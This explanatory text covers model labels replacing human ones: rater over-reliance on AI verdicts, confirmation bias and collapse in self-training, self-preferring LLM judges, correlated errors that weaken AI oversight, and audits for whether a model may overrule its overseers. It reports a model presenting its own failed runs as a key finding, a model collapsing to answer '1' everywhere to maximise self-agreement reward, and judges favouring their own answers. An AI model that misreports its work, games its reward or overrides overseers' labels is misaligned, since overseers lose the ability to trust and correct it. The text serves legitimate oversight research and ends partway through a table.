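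A rater can finish the task by agreeing with a verdict, but a rater given a quotation still has to decide whether it supports the sentence. The quotations came word for word from real web pages, so they could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. On sentences where it had, raters were slightly more accurate with quotations than without, though the difference was not significant.

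Routing difficult sentences to human raters makes over-reliance on the AI more harmful. A rater who always copied the AI would be right 87.7% of the time on the full set but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 difficult sentences, which is worse than working alone. The best form of help therefore depends on which examples the raters receive, and a developer should test it on those examples.

Some common safeguards did not prevent raters from over-relying on the AI. Raters had read warnings that the AI could be wrong, yet those who saw only its verdict and confidence still did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. In a separate test, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its mistakes, even though they were offered double their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

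Another group saw two opposing arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than unaided raters even when its verdict was right. This was a weak test of debate, because they had twice as much text to read as any other group and the AI had not been trained to argue for a chosen side.

For the final comparison, the team collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

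### When the raters improve

Some of the rise to 91.3% may reflect practice. The team had opened the assisted round to people who had taken part before, and compared it with unaided ratings from the first round. In a later round, the same pool of raters worked unaided after doing more fact-checking. Individually, they were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority votes on the 280 difficult sentences with the AI's ratings on the rest gave 90.3% accuracy. Practice could therefore account for about half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, though the number of ratings per sentence differed between rounds.

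The quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters, whose accuracy with quotations was 90.5%. Perhaps experienced raters had learned to find good evidence themselves. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, now reduced individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it hurt the raters' accuracy more as they improved.

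Human accuracy in this study changed with practice and with the information on the screen, although most theories of learning to defer treat it as fixed. Both changes affected how much people could add. The study used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from 2024, and a newer model would make fewer mistakes and have low confidence on different sentences. The threshold of 0.62 and the choice of quotations suited one model and one group of raters, so a developer who replaces either has to measure both again with gold labels.

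## How a model reinforces its own mistakes, and how to detect it

Any schedule that gives weight to a model's own predictions can reinforce the model's mistakes, because training on a wrong prediction makes the model more confident in it. The same mistake is then more likely to pass the schedule's confidence threshold. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

### A mistake over three rounds

Suppose a training set contains 100 unlabelled photographs of foxes, and the model thinks each one is probably a dog. The developer uses a fixed confidence threshold, as in FixMatch, set here to 0.80, so photographs below it have no effect on training. Foxes look alike, so suppose each round of training on the model's own "dog" labels multiplies its odds of "dog" by 1.5 on all 100 photographs. The table shows the model's probability for "dog" at the start of each round.

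| Photographs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Number with the target "dog" | 10 | 40 | 70 |

The confidence threshold of 0.80 is equivalent to odds of 4:1. In round 1, only the top ten photographs pass. Training on them raises the odds for the next thirty from 3:1 to 4.5:1, so they pass in round 2. By round 4, all 100 photographs have the wrong target. Average confidence rises from 0.67 in round 1 to 0.82 in round 3, while the model remains wrong about every photograph.

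Correct labels can stop this. If a few labelled foxes in each round multiplied the odds of "dog" by 0.6, the combined factor would be 0.9 and the odds would shrink. The first ten photographs would stay above the threshold for four rounds and then fall below it, and no others would rise above it. Neither factor is constant in a real network, but a mistake still spreads when the model's own targets raise the odds of the wrong answer more than the correct labels lower them.

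### Confirmation bias when labels are scarce

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this effect in image classification. They trained a network on the labelled images for ten epochs, then had it label the remaining images and update those pseudo-labels after every epoch. With 4,000 labels, the network misclassified 11.4% of held-out images on CIFAR-10 and 48.5% on CIFAR-100, even though it fitted its training targets closely. Mixup reduced these errors to 7.2% and 41.8%, probably because its blended labels keep the network from becoming overconfident.

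With only 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 32.1% even with mixup. Each batch of 100 images contained about one real label, too few to counter the network's early mistakes. The team repeated the labelled images so that every batch had a minimum number of them, and found that this reduced confirmation bias.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias in FlexMatch grew worse as labels became scarcer. Adding pseudo-labels from another source helped most at the start of training, when the network's own pseudo-labels were least accurate.

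### Reasoning models trained on their own majority answer

Reinforcement learning can create the same loop. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The most common final answer became the label, and only solutions that reached that answer earned a reward. Training used no outside labels, so w was 1 throughout.

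This can work because the model's most common answer to a problem is usually more accurate than a single attempt. If 60% of its attempts are right and its mistakes are scattered, the most common answer is almost certain to be right, and the reward makes right answers more frequent. But if 30% of the attempts are right and 45% share one wrong answer, the most common answer will usually be wrong, and training will reinforce it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, rewarding the most likely answer eventually drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

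Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. Whichever set the model trained on, its peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training. The table compares these runs with training on gold labels.

| Training problems | Best result | With longer training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME competition, 919 | About the same as with gold labels | No collapse in ten passes |
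| MATH, 12,000 | About the same as with gold labels | Collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO, 17,398 | 75% of the final accuracy with gold labels | Decline after 400 to 600 steps |

Each step used 16 problems, so the decline on DAPO began about halfway through the first pass. Repeated training on the same wrong answers can't have caused it. Ten passes through the AIME problems took only about 570 steps, so that run may have ended too soon to collapse.

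After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model wrote incoherent text and then answered "1" to every problem. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward because all 32 attempts agree. With gold labels, the same model kept improving slowly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH.

Later experiments found similar failures. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three methods that trained models on their own rewards all collapsed on two sets of mathematics problems. The model trained on majority answers began writing shorter solutions, and sometimes gave "0" as its final answer after correct working. The model rewarded for confident predictions eventually repeated a few tokens until it reached the length limit.

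*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several models and subjects over long training runs. Majority-answer training stayed stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics problems. Even in that setting, rewarding the model for its own certainty caused a collapse after about 200 steps.

### Why accuracy improves before it collapses

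Wilson traced the early gains from training on partly wrong answers to the way each update combines many problems. In one batch, the model's majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The batch's combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because what the model learned from the other problems outweighed the wrong labels.

Unrelated errors largely cancel out. If 100 wrong labels push the model with equal strength, their combined push is about 10 times as strong as a single label's when their directions are unrelated, and 100 times as strong when they all push the same way. Wilson measured the errors in five models' majority answers and found them no more aligned than the effects of a random reward. On average, the majority answers therefore moved each model in the same direction as gold labels did.

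The proof allows any error rate if the errors are unrelated and the batch is large enough, but it also shows that a larger batch cannot remove errors that share a direction. Wilson expects self-generated labels to fail on common misconceptions and on problems that training revisits until their errors accumulate. Answering "1" to everything is an extreme case of a shared error, which probably explains why training can help for hundreds of steps and then fail abruptly. Developers therefore need to track both how many errors a model makes and whether those errors are becoming more alike.

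### Models that judge their own answers

Most questions have no final answer to put to a vote. For these, Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model writes several replies to a prompt, scores them itself, and is then trained to prefer the ones it scored highest. The updated model writes and scores the replies in the next round. If it tends to overrate long replies, each round makes its replies longer, and the scores rise even if the replies are no better.

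Evidence on whether models favour their own answers is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine rated it too harshly, and three showed no clear bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), which seems to report on the same study, adds that more capable models were no less biased.

Some of this apparent favouritism is an inability to recognise mistakes. A model that solves a problem wrongly will often find the same wrong solution convincing when it acts as the judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates this inability from actual favouritism by comparing a judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for those of similarly capable models. On mathematics problems, this adjustment removed 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a broad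 collection of exam questions, seven of the 11 judges still significantly favoured their own answers.

Both causes reinforce mistakes during training, but they need different remedies. Hiding who wrote an answer can't help a judge that doesn't recognise the mistake, and it may do little against favouritism either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, although one would expect the bias to increase. Seven of the eight models were still biased when the scoring instructions were removed. A schedule that let such a judge choose between its own answer and a human label could override labels it should have kept.

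A model can also misread the consequences of its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities.

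### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

One safeguard is to have another model check each prediction, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose both are wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and the shared answer is right 94% of the time. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, they agree on 80% of the questions, but the shared answer is right only 87.5% of the time. If they make all the same mistakes, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the check adds nothing. In these examples the agreement rate rises as the check becomes less useful, so a developer can't choose a checker by agreement rate alone.

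*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that this kind of overlap is a growing problem because more capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Models from the same family may be particularly poor checks on each other. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the other model's output.

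The two networks in Co-teaching make partly different mistakes, but both can learn the same systematic error because they train on the same labels. A model from another developer is probably more independent, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

Developers can use gold labels to measure how much two models' errors overlap. If the first model is wrong on 80 of 400 gold examples, they can count how many of those 80 the second model also gets wrong. A second model with lower overall accuracy may still be the better checker if it catches more of the first model's errors.

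### Warning signs and what they miss

The most reliable sign that a model is reinforcing its own mistakes is falling accuracy on a fixed gold set. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used them to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to stop training near the peak.

An expert-labelled gold set can miss a mistake that affects a small group. If one image in a hundred shows a fox, a gold set of 400 contains about four. Getting all four wrong lowers accuracy by one percentage point, less than the standard error of 1.5 points for a model that is 90% accurate. The gold set also misses any mistake that the model shares with the experts.

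Confidence that rises without a matching rise in accuracy is another sign. On DAPO, the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped just as its accuracy on the test problems collapsed. The KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which measures how far the trained model's predictions have moved, rose sharply at the same time. Developers can track both the reward and the KL divergence without gold labels.

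Confidence also rises when training goes well. When the team trained the model on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the reward quickly rose and then settled at about 0.9, with no collapse. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to compare confidence with accuracy on gold labels. An overall average can also hide the problem. In the fox example, confidence rises by 0.15 between the first and third rounds, but if foxes make up 1% of the data, this adds only 0.0015 to the average.

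A third sign is a loss of variety in the answers across problems. Developers can track the share of problems that receive the most common final answer. In the collapsed DAPO model, this share reached 100%. Variety among attempts at the same problem is less informative. Shafayat and colleagues also trained and tested a model on the same 30 problems from AIME 2024. Its attempts at each problem came to agree almost completely, yet its accuracy stayed high.

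It is safer to track final answers, wording and length separately, because models fail in different ways. The collapsed model's text was close to random, so a measure of variety in its wording would have risen while its final answers became identical. Co-rewarding's confidence-based method failed in the opposite way, with the model repeating the same few tokens. Even these measures can miss a model that has learned many different misconceptions, because its answers can stay varied while all being wrong.

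Overrides that concentrate in one group or topic can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the averages. If a schedule changes 70 of 100 "fox" labels to "dog" but overrides only 1% of other labels, the developer should check the foxes first. The labels may still be wrong. For example, a good model would override many of the workers' labels for pine trees in CIFAR-100. Experts have to check a sample to find out whether the mistakes come from the labels or the model.

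Counting overrides by topic misses a bias that affects every topic equally, such as a preference for long answers. To find it, developers also need to group overrides by features of the answers, including length, style and which model wrote them.

### Stopping the loop

The quickest response is to lower w. If the model gives a fox photograph a 0.93 probability of "dog" and the remaining 0.07 to "fox", then "fox" becomes the more probable class in the target again once w falls below about 0.54. But the model has already learned the mistake, and a mixed target corrects it slowly. With w = 0.4 and soft predictions, the push towards "fox" is only 60% as strong as with the label alone. For a group where the overrides are clearly wrong, setting w to zero until the model recovers is better.

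Restoring the original labels removes wrong targets that the schedule has already stored. This requires the developer to have kept those labels and a record of which ones the schedule changed. Restoring labels also brings back the labellers' own mistakes, so a developer should first check a sample of overrides in the affected group. If most are correct, restoring all the labels there would add more errors than it removes. For examples that never had a label, the developer can drop the stored targets instead.

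If the mistake has spread widely, correcting the targets may not be enough, and the developer may have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The checkpoint needs to be from before the mistake began to spread, which may be well before anyone noticed it. In the fox example, the wrong targets start in round 1, but a developer who watches for concentrated overrides might not notice until round 3. The developer also has to discard any labels the model produced after the chosen checkpoint, or the retrained model will learn the same errors from them.

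Retraining with the same settings is likely to end in the same failure. As one alternative, Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed during training. This kept training stable, and the best accuracy was about the same as with constantly updated answers. The original model's mistakes remain in those labels, but they can't grow as the new model changes.

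Training on easier problems also helped. Three passes over the easiest third of DAPO gave about the same accuracy as training on all the problems with gold labels. Choosing problems by how often the model's attempts agreed worked as well as choosing them by its true accuracy, so the selection needs no gold labels. The team warned that a collapse could still occur with longer training. *Co-rewarding* instead takes its labels from the model's majority answer to a rephrased version of each question. This usually did better than ordinary majority-answer training, even when that training used both versions of the questions.

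Of these responses, only fresh human labels add information from outside the model. Some of the examples to label should come from the group where the warning signs appeared, and the rest from a random sample, in case the model makes the same mistake elsewhere. Raters should label them without seeing the model's answers, because people tend to follow those answers even when they are wrong. When there are few new labels, repeating them so that every batch contains some, as Arazo and colleagues did, keeps the model's own targets from overwhelming them.

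## Testing whether the model may replace a label

Before a schedule overrides any labels, a developer can test whether the overrides would do more good than harm. The most direct test is to have experts decide which is right when the model and the label disagree. If no expert can settle that, the developer can compare the model with ordinary annotators, but passing that test supports a weaker conclusion.

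### Who is right when the two disagree

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model should override labels, because it mostly reflects examples on which the two agree and an override changes nothing. Suppose two models are each five points more accurate than the labels on a yes-or-no task with 1,000 examples. The first disagrees with 5% of the labels and is right every time it does, so its overrides correct 50 labels and spoil none. The second disagrees with 25% of the labels and is right in 60% of those cases, so its overrides correct 150 labels and spoil 100. Average accuracy can also hide groups of examples on which a model does poorly, such as the low-confidence sentences in the DeepMind study of fact-checking.

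The odds rule predicts how often the model wins a disagreement, provided its assumptions hold. An audit measures this directly:

1. List the overrides that the schedule would make, and draw a random sample of them.
2. Have experts find the right answer by a more careful method than the labellers used, without telling them which answer came from the model.
3. Count how often the model is right, how often the label is right, and how often neither is.

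Suppose the labels are one radiologist's readings of chest X-rays, either "pneumonia" or "healthy". Experts who can see each patient's later test results judge 200 cases where the model and the radiologist disagree. The model is right in 130 of them, or 65%, and the radiologist in the other 70. The 95% confidence interval, by the score method, runs from about 58% to 71%. The whole interval is above 50%, so overriding these labels would almost certainly remove more errors than it added.

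When there are more than two possible answers, the model and the label can both be wrong. Overriding the label then replaces one wrong answer with another, so these cases don't count for or against overriding. If the model were right in 90 of the 200 cases, the label in 60 and neither in 50, overriding would correct 30 more labels than it spoiled, even though the model would be right less than half the time.

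### What a wrong override costs

So far a wrong override has counted the same as a missed correction. Let C be the cost of a wrong override, B the cost of leaving a wrong label in place, and r the share of disagreements in which the model is right. With two possible answers, overriding pays when r × B is greater than (1 − r) × C, which gives

r > C / (B + C).

If a wrong override does four times as much harm as a missed correction, overriding is worthwhile only when the model is right more than 80% of the time. For the 200 X-rays, overriding would prevent 130 units of harm and cause 70 × 4 = 280, so it is not justified. More checks would probably not change this, because even the top of the interval is well below 80%.

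| Cost of a wrong override, relative to a missed correction | Model must be right more than | Result of the audit (58% to 71%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Override |
| 1.5 times | 60% | Undecided |
| 2 times | 67% | Undecided |
| 4 times | 80% | Keep the labels |

At a cost ratio of 1.5, the estimate of 65% is above the threshold, but the bottom of the interval is not. If the share stayed at 65%, about 350 checks would be enough to decide.

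The developer should choose the ratio before seeing the results, since almost any audit passes at some ratio. The ratio may depend on the direction of the change. Changing a label from "pneumonia" to "healthy" could teach the model to miss an illness, while the opposite change could teach it to raise false alarms. Each direction may therefore need its own threshold and sample.

An audit that rules out overriding labels in general may still support overriding them when the model is confident. Suppose the model's confidence was above 0.95 in 80 of the 200 cases, and it was right in 72 of those, or 90%. The interval is 81% to 95%, which is above even the 80% threshold. In the other 120 cases it was right only 58 times, or 48%. If the developer picked the 0.95 cut-off after looking at these results, part of the success may be luck, so the developer should test the cut-off on a fresh sample.

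### Different answers for different groups

Suppose the same 200 cases include 150 X-rays of adults and 50 of children, and the model is right in 112 of the adult cases and 18 of the children's, which again makes 130. The model is then right in 75% of the adult cases (interval 67% to 81%) and 36% of the children's (24% to 50%). If wrongly replacing a label is as harmful as wrongly keeping one, the developer should override the adult labels and keep the children's. Overriding both because the model is right in 65% of cases overall would make the children's labels worse.

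A simple random sample may contain only a few cases from a small group, so it is better to check a fixed number in each group and weight the groups by their real shares to get an overall figure. A hundred checks per group give a margin of error of at most ten percentage points. Testing many groups also produces some passes by luck. If overriding has no benefit in any of 20 groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, one group will pass on average.

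### The Alternative Annotator Test

Many labels, such as whether a reply is supportive or a summary is coherent, depend on what people think, so no later test result can settle a disagreement about them. For such tasks, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that compares the model with the human annotators. They argue that accuracy against the majority vote can't settle whether a model may replace people, because there is no standard score at which a model becomes good enough.

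The test needs at least three annotators who label the same items. Between 50 and 100 randomly chosen items are usually enough.

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and what share agree with the annotator set aside.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as that annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
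4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the annotator's figure minus a margin.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people label a reply "safe", "safe" and "unsafe", and the model labels it "safe". If we set the third person aside, the model agrees with both of the other people and the third person agrees with neither, so the model does better. If we set the first person aside instead, the model and the first person each agree with one of the other two, so they tie.

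The margin allows for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon et al. suggest 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are trained, and 0.2 when they are experts. The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 items the model does better than an annotator on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model then does at least as well as the annotator on 80% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 85%. The model wins with a margin of 0.2 but not with a margin of 0.1, because with so few items the true gap could easily be more than ten points. In the experiments, almost every model failed with margins below 0.05, and almost all passed with margins above 0.3.

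The suggested margins are most lenient for experts, whose time costs the most, but mistakes often do the most harm on tasks that need experts. Calderon and colleagues accept that the harm from mistakes can justify a different margin, and they suggest that high-stakes uses could require the model to beat more than half of the annotators.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied between questions about the same item. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer therefore has to run the test separately for each kind of question.

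If only one trusted expert is available, the developer can recruit less expert annotators and test whether the model matches the expert better than they do. The model can pass this test easily if the recruits are weak, so the team asks researchers to publish who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement by comparing panels of labels instead of individual people:

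1. Draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the dataset.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one label, chosen at random, with the model's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate the agreement within each type of panel across all the items.
5. Check whether the mixed panels' agreement is above the human panels' agreement minus a margin.
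6. Repeat the whole procedure several hundred times. The model passes if the mixed panels clear the bar in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

The model may therefore increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, agreement in the mixed panels must stay above 0.56, and if it is 0.90, above 0.89. For panels of more than three, the margin shrinks in proportion because replacing one label has less effect.

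In simulations where the right answers were known, the test with 100 items passed 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and with 200 items it passed 98%. It passed fewer than 5% of the less accurate models.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks for reasoning before the answer, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95 (47%). Part of that increase may be luck, because trying several methods on the same items gives a model more chances to pass. With the best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, models passed in 83 pairs.

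Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on which model it was. With the default prompt, every model passed at rating restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging how lonely the writer of a text was. People agreed almost perfectly on loneliness, at 0.90, but replacing one label in three with the best model's answer lowered agreement to 0.61.

Models that passed the test with 300 items could typically have passed with as few as 111. This figure leaves out models that failed with 300 items but might have passed with more, so it is a rough guide for planning. Tasks with only two possible answers or few labels per item need more items.

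One dataset, a version of CIFAR-10 with many human labels per picture, also has reference labels, so it can be used to check whether accurate models pass the test and inaccurate ones fail. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works where most people are right.

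### What agreement cannot show

Passing either test supports having the model label new examples in place of one more annotator, but overwriting labels that people have already given needs stronger evidence. If a model is exactly as accurate as the annotator on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements, so replacing the annotator's labels gains nothing. A model can also pass while being slightly worse than people, because the tests allow a margin.

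Agreement also doesn't show that the people were right. Suppose three annotators all make the same mistake on 20% of items and make independent mistakes on 5% of the rest. In the Alternative Annotator Test, a model that is always right does worse than each annotator on 20% of the items and better on only about 4%. This 16-point gap is larger than the margin for trained annotators, so the perfect model fails, while a model that copies the shared mistake passes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test also can't detect such errors, which only the audit with gold labels can reveal.

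A model can also pass by giving the most common answer. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, people rated how consistent summaries were with their sources and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, was the only model to pass on this question. Across the whole dataset, however, its scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

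Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other, because a model that answers at random can also pass. Replacing one label in three with a random answer removes about two-thirds of a panel's agreement. If human agreement is 0.60, the loss is 0.40, far more than the margin of 0.04, and the random model fails. If human agreement is 0.05, the loss is about 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095, and the random model can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. This excludes several of their preference datasets, including comparisons of generated images (agreement of 0.12), videos (0.04) and speech (0.01).

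High agreement with the whole group can hide disagreement with a smaller one. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from two groups with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, while one that faithfully followed a much smaller group rarely did. They found a milder version of this in DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed against all the raters together. When the team repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three all narrowly failed among the 22 Latinx raters. This is weak evidence of a real difference, but the pooled test did not reveal any.

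Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version of the test for cases where the variety of human views matters. It fails a model that raises agreement too much as well as one that lowers it. This version needs far more data, since even with 300 items it passed only 52% of simulated models that were exactly as accurate as people. We can't use an agreement test to decide whether training should preserve a minority's view, because that is a question of values.

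### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Sometimes a developer only needs an average, such as the noise rate or the share of proposed overrides that are correct. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate such an average from many model labels and a few human ones. The method subtracts the model's average error on the human-labelled sample, much as Xia and colleagues' corrected training loss does. It also gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the correction.

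Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that depends on how useful the model's labels turn out to be:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average on the large set − model's average on the human sample).

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ = 0, and λ = 1 gives the original method. This λ applies to an average over many examples, unlike the trust weight w in a training target.

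Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 chatbot replies break a rule. The model flags 24% of them. Experts check another 400 replies and flag 80, or 20%. The model flags 100 of the same 400, including 70 of the 80 that the experts flagged. The table compares three estimates.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 20.0% | ±3.9 points |
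| Original method | 1 | 19.0% | ±3.2 points |
| Best weight | 0.64 | 19.4% | ±2.8 points |

The best weight comes from the 400 replies that have both kinds of label:

λ = covariance of the human and model labels / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the model labels],

where n is the number of human-labelled examples and N the number with only a model label. Here the covariance is 0.125, the variance is 0.1875 and n/N is 0.04, so λ is 0.64. The result is as precise as about 800 human labels would be on their own. If the model's labels had nothing to do with the experts', the covariance would be close to zero and the estimate would fall back on the human labels.

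*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives a rule for how much human labeling this saves. When the large set is much bigger than the human sample, the share saved is about the square of the correlation between the two sets of labels. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the human labels, and one of 0.7 saves 49%. The correlation of 0.72 in the example above saves about half.

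They tested the method on machine translation by estimating how much better one system was than another. Used alone, one language-model judge's scores produced very narrow 95% intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human scores, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

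The method can also make the disagreement audit more precise. Suppose a second model judges every proposed override and experts judge 200 of them. If the second model's verdicts correlate at 0.6 with the experts', the audit becomes as precise as one with about 310 expert checks. The interval around 65% would narrow from about 58–71% to roughly 60–70%. A second model that makes the same mistakes as the first would correlate less with the experts and help less.

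The usual formulas are less reliable with small human samples. Gao and colleagues found that the standard test's false positive rate could then exceed the stated 5%, and they propose a version based on random reshuffling for such cases. Using the same human labels to choose λ and to calculate the interval can also make the interval too narrow, a problem they leave unsolved. Even a precise average doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong.

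### When a passed test expires

Prediction-powered inference requires that the model has not learned from the data used in the estimate, and that the human-labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution (*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, 2025). The audit and the agreement tests depend on similar conditions, and a trust schedule can violate both conditions during a single training run.

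A new model needs a new test, even if it is more accurate on average, because it makes different mistakes. A new prompt needs one too, since changing the prompt changed some of the results in AltRA-Test. So does a new task or population. The models that judged the colour of skin lesions well could not be trusted to judge their shape, and passing a test on adult X-rays would not show that a model can label children's X-rays.

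An audit's result can also stop being valid once the schedule has used it to override labels. Suppose there are 1,000 disagreements like those in the X-ray audit, and the model is right in 650. The schedule first overrides the human label in the 400 where the model's confidence is above 0.95, and 360 of these overrides are correct. The model is right in only 290 of the remaining 600 disagreements, or 48%. A developer who also overrode these labels, because the audit had found the model right in 65% of disagreements, would add more errors than they removed.

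Once the schedule replaces some labels, the model trains on its own answers, so its agreement with the current labels rises whether or not those answers are right. Later tests should use the original labels and gold examples kept out of training.

Reinforcement learning also steers the chatbot towards replies that its judge overrates. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their survey that good accuracy on the old comparisons then doesn't guarantee good accuracy on the new replies. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of ordinary comparisons and 45% of those involving very long replies. If long replies appear in 10% of comparisons, its overall accuracy is 90%. If the chatbot learns to write long replies and they come to appear in 60% of comparisons, the same judge's accuracy falls to 65%, but it would still score 90% on the old test comparisons.

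Developers therefore need fresh samples of the model's current outputs, at least before each large increase in w. But repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail, ten independent tests give about a 40% chance of at least one false pass. Lowering the chance to 0.5% per test keeps the chance across all ten tests below 5%, but each test then needs more human labels to have the same chance of passing a model that should pass.

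## Who decides that the model may overrule its overseers

Even if a model's overrides of a radiologist's labels would correct far more errors than they caused, the hospital would still have to decide whether to allow them, and the radiologist, managers and patients may disagree. The model's better record is a strong argument for allowing overrides when a label reports a fact, but a much weaker one when the label expresses what somebody wants.

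### Facts, preferences and decisions

A later test can prove the label "pneumonia" wrong, but the label "I prefer the shorter reply" describes the rater's own preference, which the rater can get wrong only in limited ways, such as by misreading a reply. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that annotation projects usually treat differences between annotators as noise to be minimised. Some of those differences come from real disagreement, subjective questions, or questions with several plausible answers.

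Treating such differences as noise makes the odds rule unfair to the annotators. Suppose that 60% of people find each joke in a dataset harmless and 40% find it offensive. Two random people then disagree about 48% of the jokes, and the formula for estimating noise from repeated annotation gives p = 0.4, which lets the model override a label with odds of only 1.5 to 1. The more people's tastes differ, the less confidence the model needs to overrule them, even though none of them is mistaken. A target of 0.6 harmless and 0.4 offensive would describe these people accurately, and a developer can produce it by keeping every label.

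Many labels mix facts with preferences. A rater might choose a reply that names the wrong president because it is more courteous. If the developer asks separately which reply is accurate and which one the rater likes, the model can correct the rater's answer about accuracy without changing the stated preference.

Other labels are decisions. A doctor may correctly predict that a patient will regret refusing an operation, but the refusal still stands because the choice belongs to the patient. The same is true when a user tells an assistant not to send an email. Apart from slips, such as clicking the wrong button, these labels contain no errors for a model to correct.

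### Why behaviour cannot separate mistakes from values

Even a capable model can't work out from people's behaviour alone which of their choices are mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which contains all the person's biases and turns those wants into actions, the only part an observer sees.

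Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two replies. Each row of the table explains this behaviour perfectly.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Reply that would serve the rater |
|---|---|---|
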